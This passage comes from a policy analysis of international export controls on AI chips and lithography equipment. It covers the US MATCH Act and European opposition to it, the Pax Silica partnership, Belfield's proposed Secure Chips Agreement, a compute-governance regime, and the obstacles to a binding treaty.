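Suppose the committee text became law on 1 January 2027 and the agencies listed ASML's immersion lithography machines, which the original bill names. The Netherlands would have until 29 August to stop their sale to China, or until 28 October with the extension. If it did not, the Commerce Department could claim jurisdiction over the machines because they contain chips made with American technology. It could also bar ASML's American suppliers from providing parts for machines bound for China.

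If the Netherlands later adopted matching controls, the United States could lift its own. It would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the Dutch had "materially weakened" theirs, and the committee text explicitly covers weakening through licensing practice. An ally that listed the equipment but approved every sale, as Wassenaar allows its members to do, would therefore lose its exemption.

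The Act would therefore bind allies much more tightly than any regime does, without giving them a vote. US agencies would choose which equipment to control and judge whether foreign controls were good enough. An ally would comply mainly to keep its own licensing office in charge, though that office would have little left to decide.

The deadlines are also tight. Japan and the Netherlands needed about half a year to act in 2023, even though they had already agreed to do so. The committee text might give a willing government enough time, but is unlikely to if that government must first change its laws. SIPRI reports that some American observers expect the effort to fail unless the United States returns to serious negotiations with its partners.

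The Dutch government has lobbied against the Act since June. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament, "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). Four days later Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Germany has its own interest because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. The account comes from Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which draws on POLITICO. As China's state news agency, Xinhua has reason to publicise a quarrel between allies, but the ministers' objections are on the record.

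Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said after the meeting that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that European controls had no leakage. The claim about leakage does not address the American complaint, which is mostly about sales that European law allows. His argument for agreement is stronger, because a government forced to adopt a control has little reason to look hard for violations, and Washington would depend on Dutch officials to find out where the machines end up.

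The bill has still advanced quickly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), which lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors. Congressional leaders then agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

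Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, included the MATCH Act and that the House could vote within days. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told them that negotiators had softened the Act, but that it would still ban the use of US technology in several advanced tools that companies are currently allowed to export to China.

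The same defence bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require a licence for remote access to AI chips. This would partly address the allies' complaint that the United States asks them for sacrifices it does not make itself. But Washington still lets Nvidia sell the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell, to China case by case.

### Supply-chain partnerships

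In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Its early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Singapore and Israel.

The founding declaration is non-binding and refers only in general terms to protecting sensitive technologies. It has no control list, no common licensing policy and no duty to report refused sales, so a government could sign it without changing any of its export rules.

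Pax Silica is interesting for export controls mainly because its members include Singapore and Israel, which are outside Wassenaar, but not Russia or China. It also gives governments a reason to join by offering investment and reliable supplies. Members could later use it to negotiate controls, although some might lose interest if joining meant losing sales. CSIS considered older groupings, such as the AUKUS defence partnership and the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States), too narrow for this purpose.

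### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes tying restrictions on chips or equipment to how a country regulates its AI industry, unlike the proposals above. The model is Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids exports of nuclear material and specialised equipment unless the recipient accepts the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards on the material.

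Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that did not meet the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. To meet them, a state would have to regulate the companies that train the most powerful models. It might require these companies to assess risks before a training run, protect the finished model from theft and let auditors into their data centres. A state that fell short could regain access by fixing the problem.

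The agreement would grow out of the present export controls in four phases:

1. Chip companies give each advanced chip a unique identity and report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for passing the chip on properly, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, such as a way to verify a chip's location.
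4. Members withhold chips from states outside the safeguards system.

Few countries would have to agree to the controls at the start. Belfield notes that each dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The controls would also be narrow, because the best AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips.

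Belfield argues that governments that regulate their own AI companies would take part to prevent a "compute haven" elsewhere from undercutting them. Importers would take part to keep buying chips, since any they stockpiled would soon be outdated.

This last incentive is both the proposal's best feature and its weakest point. The nuclear treaty offers help with peaceful technology in return for restraint, and the Secure Chips Agreement would similarly offer chips. But the offer has value only if a country cannot get the chips on easier terms. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the American controls cut China off from advanced chips entirely, so the agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. Since January 2026, China has been able to buy H200s without accepting any safeguards on AI. The offer also loses value as Chinese companies make better chips of their own.

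Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown substitutes, though the present controls already do. It would also divide the world into states allowed to have the technology and states denied it, a common complaint about the nuclear treaty. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips but had little regulation of advanced AI when Belfield wrote, might resent this most. China would probably be outside the agency at first, which would make the agreement easier to negotiate but leave the agency without authority over its members' main rival.

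### A pause button for computing

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving governments the ability to stop the training of dangerously powerful AI systems anywhere. The proposal uses Wassenaar and the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as models. Export controls would be one of eleven tools, along with others such as production quotas, a global chip registry and chips that cannot exceed a set amount of computation.

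They judge any such tool by whether it has clear rules, enforcement and verification. Wassenaar has detailed rules, but it leaves enforcement to national law and has no verification. Most members do write its list into law, so the argument that rules without enforcement are ignored is too pessimistic about Wassenaar. The warning that cheating goes unnoticed without verification fits it better.

A limit on training would need much more verification than a list of goods does. One possible threshold is 10²⁵ calculations for a single training run. By Nvidia's figures, 10,000 H100s could do that many 16-bit calculations in about 12 days at full speed, or in a month at 40% of it. A company could instead use the same chips that month to answer customers' questions, and an official could not tell from the export papers which it had done. Inspectors would need access to the data centre or to records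 from the chips.

The threshold would also have to fall over time as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission change the Act's computing thresholds by delegated act, the same instrument it uses to update Annex I.

The proposals do not claim that governments are ready to adopt them, and some of the necessary hardware does not exist yet. A state would join only if it feared the technology more than it feared falling behind, and believed that its rivals would stop too.

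### Would governments accept a treaty?

Governments kept Wassenaar informal largely to avoid ratification, keep the lists easy to change, and protect their freedom of action on security. All three motives would apply to an agreement on AI computing, though not equally.

The need to change thresholds is the easiest problem to solve. The Non-Proliferation Treaty states the duty to require safeguards in a few lines, without listing the equipment it covers. The informal Zangger Committee drew up that list and can revise it without amending the treaty. A chip treaty could likewise leave its performance limits to a committee, provided that the committee did not need unanimity to change them.

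Ratification would be harder, because two-thirds of the US Senate would have to accept an agreement that restricted American companies more than those of any other country. Support in Congress for the MATCH Act is weak evidence that the Senate would agree, since that Act would mostly restrict foreign firms. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, and AI companies could make the same argument about their data centres.

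Sovereignty is the greatest obstacle, since inspections intrude on a country much more than a common control list does. Careful design could reduce the loss of sovereignty. Wasil and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-member board reserves 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology. A chip agency could similarly give the main chip-producing states permanent seats, so that they had influence without each holding a veto.

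Governments could also agree to inspections without a new treaty. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political agreement, yet Iran accepted extensive monitoring beyond its existing treaty duties. The risk is that a party may leave, as the United States did in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran later began to exceed the deal's limits. A treaty might not have prevented this, as Russia's suspension of New START shows, but governments usually face greater consequences for leaving a treaty than a political agreement.

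Taiwan is a further reason to prefer an informal agreement. No chip agreement can work without it, but most countries do not recognise it as a state, and China would object strongly to Taiwan signing a security treaty. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory". Negotiators could try a similar formula for chips, but China accepted that one as part of its own entry into the organisation and would have no such reason to accept one for chips.
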